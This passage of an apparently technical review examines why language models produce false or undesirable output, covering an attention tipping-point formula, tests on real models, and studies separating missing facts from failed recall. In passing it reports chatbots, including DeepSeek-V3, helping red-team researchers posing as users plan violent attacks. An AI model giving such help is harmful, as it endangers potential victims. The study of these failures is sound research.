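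$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i e^{P_i \cdot G}\,(P_i \cdot G - P_i \cdot B)}{e^{G \cdot G}\,(G \cdot B - G \cdot G)} - g ,$$

rounded up to a whole number. The $P_i$ are the vectors of the prompt's tokens, leaving out any that are themselves good tokens, and $g$ is the number of those. The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favours good output over bad, with each token weighted by the attention it receives. The denominator measures how far each new good token pushes the average towards bad output.

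A good token can help the bad group because the dot product rewards length as well as direction. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, use a one-token prompt with $P = (0.383, -0.321)$, $G = (0.820, 0)$ and $B = (0.866, 0.500)$. The prompt favours the good group, since $P \cdot G$ is 0.314 and $P \cdot B$ is 0.171. But $G \cdot B$ is 0.710, while $G \cdot G$ is only 0.672. The bad arrow lies 30 degrees away from the good one but is longer, so an average pointing exactly along $G$ would select a bad token. The formula gives

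$$n^* = \frac{e^{0.314}(0.314 - 0.171)}{e^{0.672}(0.710 - 0.672)} = \frac{0.196}{0.074} = 2.65,$$

which rounds up to 3. Running the head step by step gives the same result.

| Good tokens so far | Prompt's share of the attention | Lead of good over bad | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +0.143 | Good |
| 1 | 41% | +0.037 | Good |
| 2 | 26% | +0.009 | Good |
| 3 | 19% | −0.004 | Bad |

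The good group stays ahead only while the prompt gets at least about 21% of the attention. Each new good token reduces the prompt's share, which falls below that level after the third. In this example the output then stays bad, because a bad token favours its own group even more strongly.

The delayed shift depends on the token vectors having different lengths. If all the vectors in this simplified head were equally long, none could have a larger dot product with $G$ than $G$ itself, and a reply that started well would stay good.

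### Prompts, training and answer length

A longer prompt helps only if the added tokens favour the good group. Suppose the prompt contains the token $P$ twice, separated by two filler tokens whose vectors are at right angles to both $G$ and $B$. The filler adds nothing to the numerator and the second $P$ doubles it, so the model gives six good tokens instead of three. Assuming that polite words are at right angles to the subject matter, Johnson and Huo concluded from this that "please" and "thank you" have a negligible effect. In *Multispin*, they tried a filler that was not at right angles to the other vectors, and suggested it could represent politeness. With this filler, the output changed group twice.

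Because of the formula's last term, every good token in the prompt counts as one that the model has already used up, so adding two of them to the worked example would leave only one good token before the shift. On this account, correct text in the prompt gives no protection when $G \cdot B$ exceeds $G \cdot G$.

Training affects the result by setting the vectors. In *Capturing AI's Attention*, Huo and Johnson add a small bias to the vectors and find that it rotates the boundary between the prompts' good and bad continuations, so that "EVIL" can replace "GOOD" with no change to the prompt. The worked example is just as sensitive, as changing only the length of $B$ shows.

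| Length of $B$ | Good tokens before the shift |
|---|---|
| 5% longer | 2 |
| Unchanged | 3 |
| 5% shorter | 48 |
| 6% shorter | No shift |

To forecast the exact number of tokens for a real model in this range, one would need very accurate vectors.

The prompt and the trained vectors determine $n^*$. If $n^*$ is 48 and the answer ends after 40 tokens, the reader sees only good output, which is a reason to prefer short answers. The derivation assumes greedy decoding, and sampling makes the point of the shift less exact. Other researchers have studied the separate question of whether real answers follow such a fixed course by sampling many answers and finding where they diverge.

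### Tests on real models

*Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), published in *PNAS Nexus*, presents the one-head theory and a test of it on six models. Johnson and Huo report that the formula correctly predicted the kind of shift in 94% of non-ambiguous cases, with no parameters fitted to the data. They compare their theory to a paper plane, which cannot capture all the details of modern aviation.

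A larger test followed in May. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) tested seven base models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters: two versions of GPT-2, three of Pythia and two of OPT. They asked each model three questions: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" For every question they wrote six good phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and six bad ones, such as "The Earth is flat". They ran these through each model and averaged its internal states at the second-to-last layer, obtaining $G$ from the good phrases and $B$ from the bad ones.

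The model then wrote one token of its reply. Johnson and Huo averaged the internal states over the question and this token to get a vector $C$, and calculated

$$x = C \cdot (B - G).$$

They predicted an immediately bad reply if $x$ was positive and used the formula to predict a delay if it was negative. They scored only whether the shift was immediate or delayed, and were right in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 without two cases close to the boundary.

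This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the outcome was also measured from the internal states. The test counted a shift when the vector for the text so far had a larger dot product with $B$ than with $G$. It therefore compares early and later readings of the same measure, and does not establish that the text became bad.

In a second check, this time of the text itself, Johnson and Huo had every sentence generated by the six smaller models labelled good or bad by its meaning. The labels agreed with the internal measure in 16 of 18 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from 67% to 97%. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" share most of their words, so their vectors lie close together.

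Johnson and Huo compared the 19 correct predictions with the number expected from a coin toss. A better comparison would be a rule that always predicts the more common outcome, which would beat a coin toss if most of these small models went wrong at once. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) reports the same 19 of 21 and lists unequal class sizes, dependence between cases and sensitivity to the choice of phrases among its caveats.

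The gap $x$ and the commit-abstain margin are both dot products of an internal state with the difference between two vectors. The sign of the margin determines the first token under greedy decoding, but the sign of $x$ does not determine the next token by itself. The model computes that token from the final state at the last position, whereas $x$ uses an average over all positions one layer earlier.

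### From one head to many layers

One objection is that real models have many heads in many layers, with feed-forward blocks between them. PSW Science's *The 2,523rd Meeting of the Society* records a public lecture in which Johnson compared the layers to rows of people in a movie theater passing messages forward. The messages could change so much that a formula for one row would be little help in predicting what reaches the front.

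One of Johnson and Huo's replies is that depth strengthens the competition. When they followed the flat-Earth question through Pythia-12B, $x$ slightly favoured the good group in the first few layers, then turned towards the bad group and grew to 405 times its early size. In the *PNAS Nexus* paper, they report growth of up to 617 times and find that successive layers draw the competing groups into a shared space like the one the formula assumes. Some of the growth may be trivial, since dot products also increase when vectors get longer. Even so, $x$ grew only 25-fold for a control question about the capital of France, compared with at least 327-fold for the three contested questions.

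Johnson and Huo also reply with a simulation. They put three vectors through a full transformer layer, with ten heads and a feed-forward block, using 50 sets of random weights. A bare head would have produced its first bad token at step 4. The full layer did so at step 5 in 40 of the 50 runs, and within 12 steps in all of them. But the weights were hardly random, because each head's matrices picked out that head's portion of the vector, with very little noise added. Every head therefore did nearly the same calculation as the bare one. Trained matrices look nothing like this, and the simulation does not show that the mechanism still operates with trained weights.

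The most substantial reply is the July 2026 paper, in which Huo and Johnson derive a version for any number of layers. The state at each position remains a mixture of $P$ and $G$, and the shift comes when the prompt's share of the mixture falls to

$$\frac{G \cdot (B - G)}{(P - G) \cdot (G - B)} .$$

In the worked example this is the same 21% as before, but the prompt's share changes with depth. A real layer adds the head's average to what is already in the residual stream, which at a good token's position is $G$. With one such layer, the prompt's share after one good token is therefore half of 41%, or just under 21%, so the next token is bad. A second layer brings in more of the prompt and raises the share to about 32%, so the next token is good.

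Each additional layer adds more of the prompt in the same way, so depth delays the shift. If nothing rescales the vectors between layers, the delay levels off after roughly five layers, because each position comes to attend almost entirely to itself. If every layer rescales them, the delay keeps growing. This fits poorly with Johnson and Huo's expectation, in the *Multispin* paper, that the many layers of large commercial models would make tipping more likely.

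Huo and Johnson measured how widely GPT-2 spreads its attention over earlier tokens, which they call "disorder", on 360 prompts. They then made one layer at a time attend only to the current token. This had the least effect in layers where attention was already concentrated on a few tokens, but in layers where attention was widely spread, it often reduced the output to a single repeated token. They also found that GPT-2 still tips into repetition without its feed-forward blocks, so attention alone is enough to cause that failure.

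Attention drift may not be enough to cause a fabrication. In Nguyen and colleagues' example of a confident "Yes" to an open research question, the largest single push towards answering came from a feed-forward block, which the tipping formula leaves out. The formula also assumes that each layer has one attention head, with no learned matrices and no information about word order. Huo and Johnson give an exact expression that includes attention heads with learned matrices, but it requires the attention weights from every layer, which are available only after the model has run. They accept that their mechanism does not cover every way a model can fail.

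### An independent test

In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) tested the picture of attention behind the formula, though not the formula itself. They gave GPT-2 twenty prompts such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Germany is", each with a right and a wrong continuation. They calculated how strongly each of the model's 144 heads should favour the right continuation and compared this with the model's actual preference.

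The best predictor was a head in the fourth of the model's twelve layers, with a correlation of about −0.70. The negative sign means that this head tended to push against the model's preference. Bhattacharjee and Lee regard the result as strong evidence for the spin picture, but they chose the head from 144 candidates using only twenty prompts. Even if all the heads were unrelated to the output and varied independently, there would be about a 10% chance of finding one correlated this strongly.

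Removing the head also had little effect. On a prompt about what cows eat, GPT-2 preferred the wrong answer by 0.85 logits with the head and 0.88 without it. Removing another head, which had predicted poorly overall, increased the wrong answer's lead to 1.72. Bhattacharjee and Lee conclude that the final choice depends on many heads acting together, which makes a theory built on one head harder to defend.

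### Bad output and false output

The researcher chooses the groups, and the mathematics doesn't require $G$ to be true or $B$ to be false. Swapping the labels would turn the same formula into a forecast of when output improves. Johnson and Huo use "undesirable" for content that is harmful, misleading, incorrect, repetitive or off-topic, and only some of this is fabrication. In one of their main examples, DeepSeek-V3 gives advice on long-range rifles to researchers who posed as a teenager and named a political target, and that advice is dangerous even if it is accurate.

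Much of the wider evidence concerns harm of this kind. Johnson and Huo cite a study in which eight of ten commercial chatbots helped users plan violent attacks in more than half of their responses. The rates ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo take this as a sign that the competition between groups persists despite safety training, but they did not measure that competition inside the chatbots. The wide range of rates also suggests that what developers do after pretraining matters a great deal.

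Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot turns from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The best predictor of a bad turn was the share of earlier content that was bad (odds ratio 4.7), followed by a bad message from the user immediately before (2.7). Conversation length made no clear difference. They say they published this prediction in April 2025, eleven months before the data, though the main text of that preprint deals with a single response to a prompt. The analysis used message labels and no internal states. A user who keeps returning to the same delusion could produce a similar pattern whatever the mechanism. Johnson and Huo reply that a persistent topic would make the two predictors about equally strong, but this depends on how one assumes topics persist.

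The evidence is thinner for false statements. The seven-model test included only one plain factual question, about the capital of France, and it was a control that did not count toward the score. On that question, Pythia-12B's direction from good to bad was almost unrelated to its direction for refusing (cosine similarity 0.04), but the two overlapped considerably on the other three questions (0.38 to 0.65). The measure may therefore partly reflect how objectionable a statement is, and not only whether it is false.

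The trouble with negation supports the same conclusion. If the vectors for "flat" and "not flat" are too close to separate reliably, those for two birthdays in different months may be closer still. To apply the formula to Adam Kalai's birthday, someone would also have to know the right date to write the good phrases, and so would not need a forecast. Broader groups would avoid this problem. For a medical assistant, Johnson and Huo suggest building the good group from clinical guidelines and the bad one from documented misdiagnoses, but they report no test of such groups.

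## Does the model lack the answer or fail to give it?

When asked to name the national animal of Greenland, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answers "polar bear". If the prompt also includes an instruction to be truthful and accurate, it answers "Arctic fox". Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give this example in *HACK*, a study of errors about facts that models had already stated correctly.

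The accounts differ on errors like this. The singleton bound explains why a model guesses at a birthday it never saw, but not why a model that holds the right answer gives a wrong one. Guo and Li's memory theorem has the same limit, because it concerns facts that a model cannot tell from falsehoods. The internal-circuit and tipping-point accounts don't require the fact to be missing, since the network can contain the right answer and still output something with a higher score. The incentive account applies whatever the cause of the error, because its formula uses only the chance of being right.

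The two failures also have different remedies. More training data or access to a search engine helps a model that lacks the answer. If the model has the answer but doesn't give it, rewording the question or letting the model reason first may be enough.

### Adding up the spellings

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for the right answer in the probabilities a model computes just before it answers. They put 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. The commitment step is where the model chooses the token that fixes its answer, which in such short replies is the first token.

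Many answers have several accepted names or spellings, which begin with different tokens. Yeom and colleagues therefore add the probabilities of all of them. If $S_c$ is the set of tokens that can begin answer $c$, the semantic probability mass of $c$ at step $t$ is

$$P_{\text{mass}}(t;c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid Q, y_{<t}),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far.

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 24.4% to "Saint", 13.1% to "C" and 11.5% to "St", which can all begin that answer. A few rarer forms brought the total for the right answer to 50.1%. But greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, so the model wrote "Mos", which had 31.2% and begins a wrong answer.

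Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer had a probability mass of at least 0.2 at the commitment step. By this measure, 16% to 47% of the fabrications were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size in both families. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Other wrong answers | Share that are commitment failures |
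|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion | 2,751 | 453 | 2,298 | 16% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 1,908 | 777 | 1,131 | 41% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 | 2,158 | 16% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 | 879 | 47% |

The share rises partly because larger models make far fewer of the other errors. But the number of commitment failures also grows, and in Llama it nearly doubles.

Yeom and colleagues then compared tuned models with base models of the same sizes in cases where the first token was wrong. In the tuned Qwen models, the average probability of that wrong token rose from 31% in the smallest to 57% in the largest, and in the tuned Llama models from 33% to 49%. In base models it stayed near 30% at every size they report. They conclude that instruction tuning makes larger models more decisive, whether they are right or wrong.

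The largest base models also had commitment failures (42% of errors for Qwen and 40% for Llama), so tuning is not necessarily the cause. With a cut-off of 0.1 instead of 0.2, both base models had higher rates than their tuned versions, and with 0.4 both had lower rates. This is what one would expect if tuning mainly concentrates probability on fewer tokens.

To test whether the same signal exists in longer answers, the researchers had a tuned Qwen model with 9 billion parameters write 500 replies as full sentences, then aligned the replies at the token where the answer itself began. The probability mass on the right answer was close to zero everywhere except at that token, where it averaged 0.92 in correct replies and 0.77 in wrong ones. It also separated correct replies from wrong ones best at that token, and did no better than chance within a few tokens. Part of this pattern follows from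 how the mass is defined, because "Paris" is an unlikely next word at most points in a sentence about France. The 0.77 is also hard to reconcile with an appendix to the same paper, which describes wrong long answers as having almost no mass on the right answer at any step.

### How much of this is knowledge

In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model wrote a first token of the right answer and then went wrong. When the answer was Adam Smith, for example, a model wrote "Adam Levine". The probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, but it may have belonged to Adam Levine from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish these cases. The high average of 0.77 in wrong long answers probably has the same cause, since a model that puts that much probability on the first tokens of the right answer will usually write one of them.

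In the largest tuned models, the second token also matched an accepted name in 77% to 83% of these cases. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model answering "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington". But they mark a reply correct if it contains an accepted name, so this reply would apparently count as correct. Some of the cases may also be right answers in a form missing from the list of accepted names.

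The cleaner evidence comes from the remaining 20%, where the first token was wrong as well. These cases make up between 3% and 10% of all wrong answers, much less than the headline figures. Even here, the right answer was usually much less probable than the wrong one. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the right answer had an average probability of about 0.26, compared with 0.79 in a set of correct replies that Yeom and colleagues also measured. The wrong token averaged 0.44. A model with 0.26 on the right answer and 0.44 on a wrong one has some information about the right answer but favours the wrong one.

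Large tuned models usually give almost all of the right answer's probability to one spelling, and they give the wrong token about one and a half times as much, so the Saint Basil's example is not typical of them. When Yeom and colleagues chose among groups of spellings instead of single tokens, they repaired only about 2% of these failures in the largest tuned models and about 6% in the largest base models.

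The meaning of 0.2 also depends on how many possible answers the question has. It is 73 times the chance of guessing a birthday at random, but equal to the chance of guessing which of the five oceans a trench lies in.

### Looking for the right token inside the network

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the right answer in the layers before the final scores. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions about facts such as birthplaces and authors. Their main method, the logit lens, takes the residual stream from a middle layer and converts it into token scores as if the network ended there. They compared the first token of the right answer with up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same type. They called the right answer readable if its first token outscored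 all the decoys in the middle layers.

When a model chose the wrong first token, one decoding method found the right one in 23% to 42% of cases, depending on the model. Two other methods found it in 33% to 43% and 27% to 31% of cases. A decoder trained on randomly chosen labels found it in only 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight decoys. However, the right token was readable by all three methods in only 10% to 16% of errors, so whether a particular answer counts as present depends a good deal on the decoding method.

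A readable token loses if its final score is too low. Ruscio and Thompson measure this with a margin,

$$M = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}},$$

which resembles the commit-abstain margin but compares the right answer with its strongest competitor. They then edited the network's final state so that it favoured the right token as strongly as it typically did when the model answered correctly. The right token now won in 83% to 92% of the failures. A random edit of the same size worked in less than 1%, and reducing support for the rival worked in 3% to 8%.

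Most of the remaining failures occurred because tokens can have similar vectors, so an edit that raises the right token's score can also raise a rival's. Suppose the right token has a score of 9 and its rival a score of 11. If the edit adds 4 to the right token's score and 2.5 to the rival's, the rival still has the higher score, 13.5 to 13.

Restoring the first token usually did not restore the answer. Only 31% to 38% of the full replies were correct after the edit. The rest of a name depends on later steps, which a single edit at the start does not control.

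The edit is also weak evidence of what the model had stored, because the researchers supplied the right answer themselves. If the model had been close to writing the readable answers, they should have been easier to restore than the unreadable ones. But when Ruscio and Thompson matched readable and unreadable failures by their starting margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although in three models the difference could be due to chance.

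Their better evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. They found between 18 and 45 such pairs per model. They then used activation patching to copy the residual stream from the successful run into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the network. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the copied state came from a different question. In these pairs, the model could evidently produce the fact, but whether it did depended on the prompt format.

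These numbers come from a revised version of the paper. The original code normalised the network's final state twice, which distorted every measurement at the final scores. In one model, the top token in the reconstructed scores matched the top token in the model's real scores only 16% of the time, compared with 98% after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson also withdrew their division of models into those whose right answers were too weak and those whose competing answers were too strong, as well as their claim that the effect was confined to late layers. They also fixed a grader that had accepted empty replies as correct.

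### Confident errors about known facts

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, used a stricter test of whether a model knows an answer. The model had to answer a question correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then asked the same question after a short introduction, either a child's request for help with a school project or a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. When the answer became wrong, they measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, or semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

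Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Tuning made this worse, as Yeom and colleagues' results would suggest. About 20% of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Confident errors under the two introductions overlapped more than chance would predict. When Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by probability, the overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors.

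The later *HACK* paper largely answers the objection that the story about Bob invites a mediocre answer, so the model may just be writing what a weak student would say. In that paper, Simhi and colleagues also used ordinary requests and instructions to be accurate, and models still got 4% to 12% of the known answers wrong. For facts that two models both knew, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, so the cause is unlikely to lie mainly in the facts themselves.

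*HACK* also reports the experiment that comes closest to separating ignorance from failure to answer. Simhi and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's internal states on right and wrong answers, and added it to 48 attention heads while the model answered. This steering adds no new facts, so it should help only if the model already contains the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors about known facts, and 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had got wrong six times out of six.

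The difference is consistent across the three models tested. But the models made the errors about known facts only because the prompt had been changed, so steering may have reversed the effect of that change without improving recall in general. About four in five of these errors also remained after steering, so the method cannot be used to determine whether a model knew the answer in a particular case.

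### Storage and recall in larger models

All these models are small. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the most capable at the time. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

In their terms, a model "encodes" a fact if, after reading the passage of the article that leads up to it, the model can either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. A model "knows" the fact only if it can answer four questions without the passage. Two follow the direction of the original text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reverse it (who first played at the Boardwalk?). The model answers eight times for each task, and more than half of the gradable answers must be correct.

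GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. Model size affected storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model did not encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of errors involved facts the model had encoded.

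Models failed on rare facts mainly because they could not recall what they had encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 85% from the most visited pages and 63% from the least visited. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for almost every model, but not when the model could choose from a list of answers, so a model may recognise an answer that it cannot produce.

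Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the unequal tests. A fact counts as encoded if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if it passes all four questions. If the four questions were independent, a 96% pass rate on each would produce the 85% for popular facts, and an 89% pass rate would produce the 63% for rare ones. Questions about the same fact are surely not independent, so the real effect is smaller. When only the direct questions counted, GPT-5 still failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

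The results for reasoning are more convincing, because Calderon and colleagues tested every fact with the same four questions. In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions required several steps of inference, so Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps models find what they have stored.

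This does not contradict the singleton bound, because facts on Wikipedia tend to appear in many other places. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other kinds of text. A model may still lack the birthday of someone without a Wikipedia page.

### Facts that a model can state but does not use

A model can also recall every relevant fact and still choose the wrong answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026). They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In their example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact is that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. They also asked about the added fact separately for each candidate.

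Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. For 36% to 80% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. It had failed both for at most 5.5% of them. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst made 3.4%.

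Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often terms appear together in the training text. "Special relativity" appears with Einstein so often that the association outweighs the word "not". They support this with a theorem that the model favors the more frequent association, but the theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidate answers. This excludes any effect of words in the prompt such as "not", which should decide the answer.

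A simple version of the frequency explanation also failed when Hu and colleagues tested it. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort had an error rate of 8% on those questions and 14% on the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors depend on the link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution. They could not check this because the training data are not public, and they describe their evidence as behavioural. They also note that the questions do not test whether a model invents an answer when it lacks the fact.

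### What each study counts as knowing

The most recent study, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), uses the loosest possible definition of knowledge. It took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, asked them again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, and counted the answer as accessible if any attempt was right. The answer was accessible for 62% of the questions. For another 36%, the models never gave the right answer or expressed doubt.

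A single success is weak evidence of knowledge. The typical accessible question got a right answer in only 13% to 17% of its rewordings. A model that guesses with a 5% chance of being right each time has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Kim and colleagues point out that more rewordings can only move questions into the accessible group, so the 36% is an upper limit on the share of facts that these models could not reach.

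Inviting the models to say "I don't know" reduced the 36% to 4% but left the accessible group almost unchanged at 64%. The drop appears to support the incentive account, at least where the model lacks the answer, but it does not show that the models would reliably abstain, because one expression of doubt in any of the attempts was enough to move a question out of the 36%.

The studies therefore measure quite different things.

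| Study | The model has the answer if | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | the tokens that can begin it have a combined probability of at least 20% | true of 16–47% of wrong answers |
| Ruscio and Thompson | its first token beats up to eight decoys in the middle layers | true of 23–42% of wrong first tokens |
| Simhi and colleagues | the model gives it six times out of six | 10–40% of later errors on these questions were confident |
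| Calderon and colleagues | the model supplies it after reading the passage before it | true of over 70% of GPT-5.2's failures with reasoning |
| Hu and colleagues | the model answers two separate questions about the deciding fact | true of 36–80% of wrong choices |
| Kim and colleagues | at least one further attempt gives it | true of 62% of wrong answers |

These percentages cannot be meaningfully averaged. Three of the studies also tested ways to repair errors without adding facts, and in all three the repairs worked more often when the model had been classed as having the answer. Steering repaired 13–21% of those errors, compared with 5–7% of the others, and reasoning recovered 40–65% of facts, compared with 5–20%. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the accessible errors they flagged and 4% of the others. Together with the results Ruscio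 and Thompson got by copying states between prompts, this is good evidence that missing facts do not explain all fabrication.

It is less clear that lacking an answer and failing to give it are separate conditions. A model might store facts with varying strength, and it would get a weakly stored fact right under some wordings of a question and wrong under others. A second attempt would then be more likely to succeed with a weakly stored fact than with one the model never saw. This would produce all three differences in repair rates without any special failure at the moment of answering.

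To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what the model saw in training. They could invent a set of birthdays and train a model on some of them, including some once and others hundreds of times in varied wording, and then tune a copy of the model. Miao and Kearns trained small models on invented biographies in a similar way, so the design is feasible. The birthdays left out of training would show how often each measure in the table indicates knowledge that the model doesn't have.

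If missing facts are the main cause, errors should concentrate among those unseen birthdays. If weak storage is the cause, errors should fall steadily as the model sees a date more often, and confidence should rise with accuracy. If the model fails to select an answer it has stored, errors should persist even for dates it has seen hundreds of times, some of them should be confident, and copying the internal state from a wording of the question that got the right answer should repair them. If tuning causes this failure, these errors should be more common in the tuned copy than in the base model, although both learned the same dates.

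## Is the model committed at once or in the course of the answer?

A model that can give the right answer may become committed to a wrong one at different points. The prompt may settle the outcome before the model writes anything, a single sampled token may settle it, or the error may build up over many steps.

One number makes these possibilities easier to compare. Let $r_t$ be the chance that the finished answer will be false, given the prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of the reply:

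$$r_t = P(\text{false answer} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

A researcher can estimate $r_t$ by stopping the model after $t$ tokens and sampling many endings. If the prompt determines the outcome, $r_0$ is already close to 0 or 1. If one token determines it, $r_0$ lies in between, and $r_t$ jumps when the model writes that token. If the error builds up, $r_t$ changes in many small steps. The question only arises when the model samples its tokens, since under greedy decoding $r_0$ is always 0 or 1.

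The internal-circuit account depends most on the first possibility, since the network computes the commit-abstain margin from the prompt alone. Yeom and colleagues look for a single commitment step. The tipping formula describes a gradual loss of attention to the prompt, although it assumes greedy decoding. The statistical and impossibility accounts only count false replies, so they could hold in all three cases. The incentive account requires the model to have a usable estimate of its chance of being right when it either answers or abstains. If that chance changes partway through a long reply, the model would also need a way to stop there.

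### One prompt, two outcomes

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for the point where true and false answers diverge by sampling 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.7. Some prompts were requests for facts, some contained a false premise, and some referred to invented things. A program marked each completion as true, false or neither by searching for expected words. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were true and at least two were false.

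The individual results seem to include an example of each possibility.

| Prompt | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| About the invented island nation of Veridalia | 0 | 20 |
| "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" | 3 | 17 |
| "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," | 10 | 10 |

The Veridalia prompt practically guaranteed a false answer. With Myanmar, the answer is right if the next name is "Naypyidaw" and wrong if it is "Yangon". For the Amazon prompt, Akarlar prints one true and one false completion. Both begin with "it", so the first token cannot have determined which would be true. The false one goes on to describe the river's effect on the climate, while the true one says that the river is called the Amazon before adding that it does not flow through Europe.

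Akarlar nevertheless concludes that true and false answers generally diverge at the first generated token. For each prompt, Akarlar compared six true and six false runs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' average next-token probabilities. The divergence was zero at the first step. By the next step it had passed 0.5 for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. The other two, both arithmetic, passed 0.5 one step later.

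Some of this early divergence is built into the design. The probabilities for the first token must match because every run starts from the same prompt. The probabilities for the second token depend on which first token each run drew, so they would differ even if the first token had no bearing on whether the answer was true. For the Myanmar prompt, the first token is also the start of the answer, so the runs have nowhere else to diverge. Splitting the true runs into two random groups and measuring the divergence between them would be a useful control. Akarlar reports no such control, but acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the first fork and not how it comes about.

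### Copying states between true and false runs

Akarlar then patched activations from one run into another, one layer at a time and just after the first token, to test whether the outcome of a run could still change. Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

| State copied in | Original run | Outcome measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False run, same prompt | True | Became false | 87.5% |
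| True run, same prompt | False | Became true | 33.3% |
| True run, different prompt | False | Became true | 12.5% |
| Another false run, same prompt | False | Became true | 12.5% |
| None, prompt sampled again | None | Was true | 10.4% |

The first two rows give the best layer for each direction. Akarlar takes the difference between them as a sign that false answers are like a basin that is easy for a run to enter and hard to leave.

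The evidence that patching can repair a false run is weak. The 33.3% figure represents 8 of 24 trials. It differs from sampling the prompt again with a p-value of 0.025, but from the random control, which patches in the state from a different prompt, with a p-value of 0.056. If the source of the state made no difference, a gap at least as large as the second would still arise about once in 18 experiments. Neither p-value accounts for 33.3% being the best result from 28 layers, which averaged only 16.0%. Different parts of the paper also report 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% for the same patch, at layer 20 just after the first token. If the correct figure is 20.8%, the patch would be hard to distinguish from sampling again.

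The 87.5% figure has no control, although it looks more solid. When the model answered these prompts afresh, only 10.4% of its answers were true. If a patch merely disrupted the run, so that the model in effect started over, it would turn most true runs false and about one false run in ten true. These rates are not far from the averages over all layers, 68.5% and 16.0%, and explaining them this way doesn't require a basin. Copying in a state from another true run, or from an unrelated prompt, would test this explanation.

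Another result counts against early commitment, at least for true answers. Patching layer 20 at any of the first few steps made 58–67% of true runs false, so a true answer was still easy to turn false after its first token.

### What the prompt already determines

Akarlar also trained a simple predictor to estimate each prompt's rate of false completions from the network's internal state at the end of the prompt. At layer 15, its predictions had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual rates. When Akarlar shuffled the rates among the prompts, the correlation stayed below 0.357 in 99% of trials.

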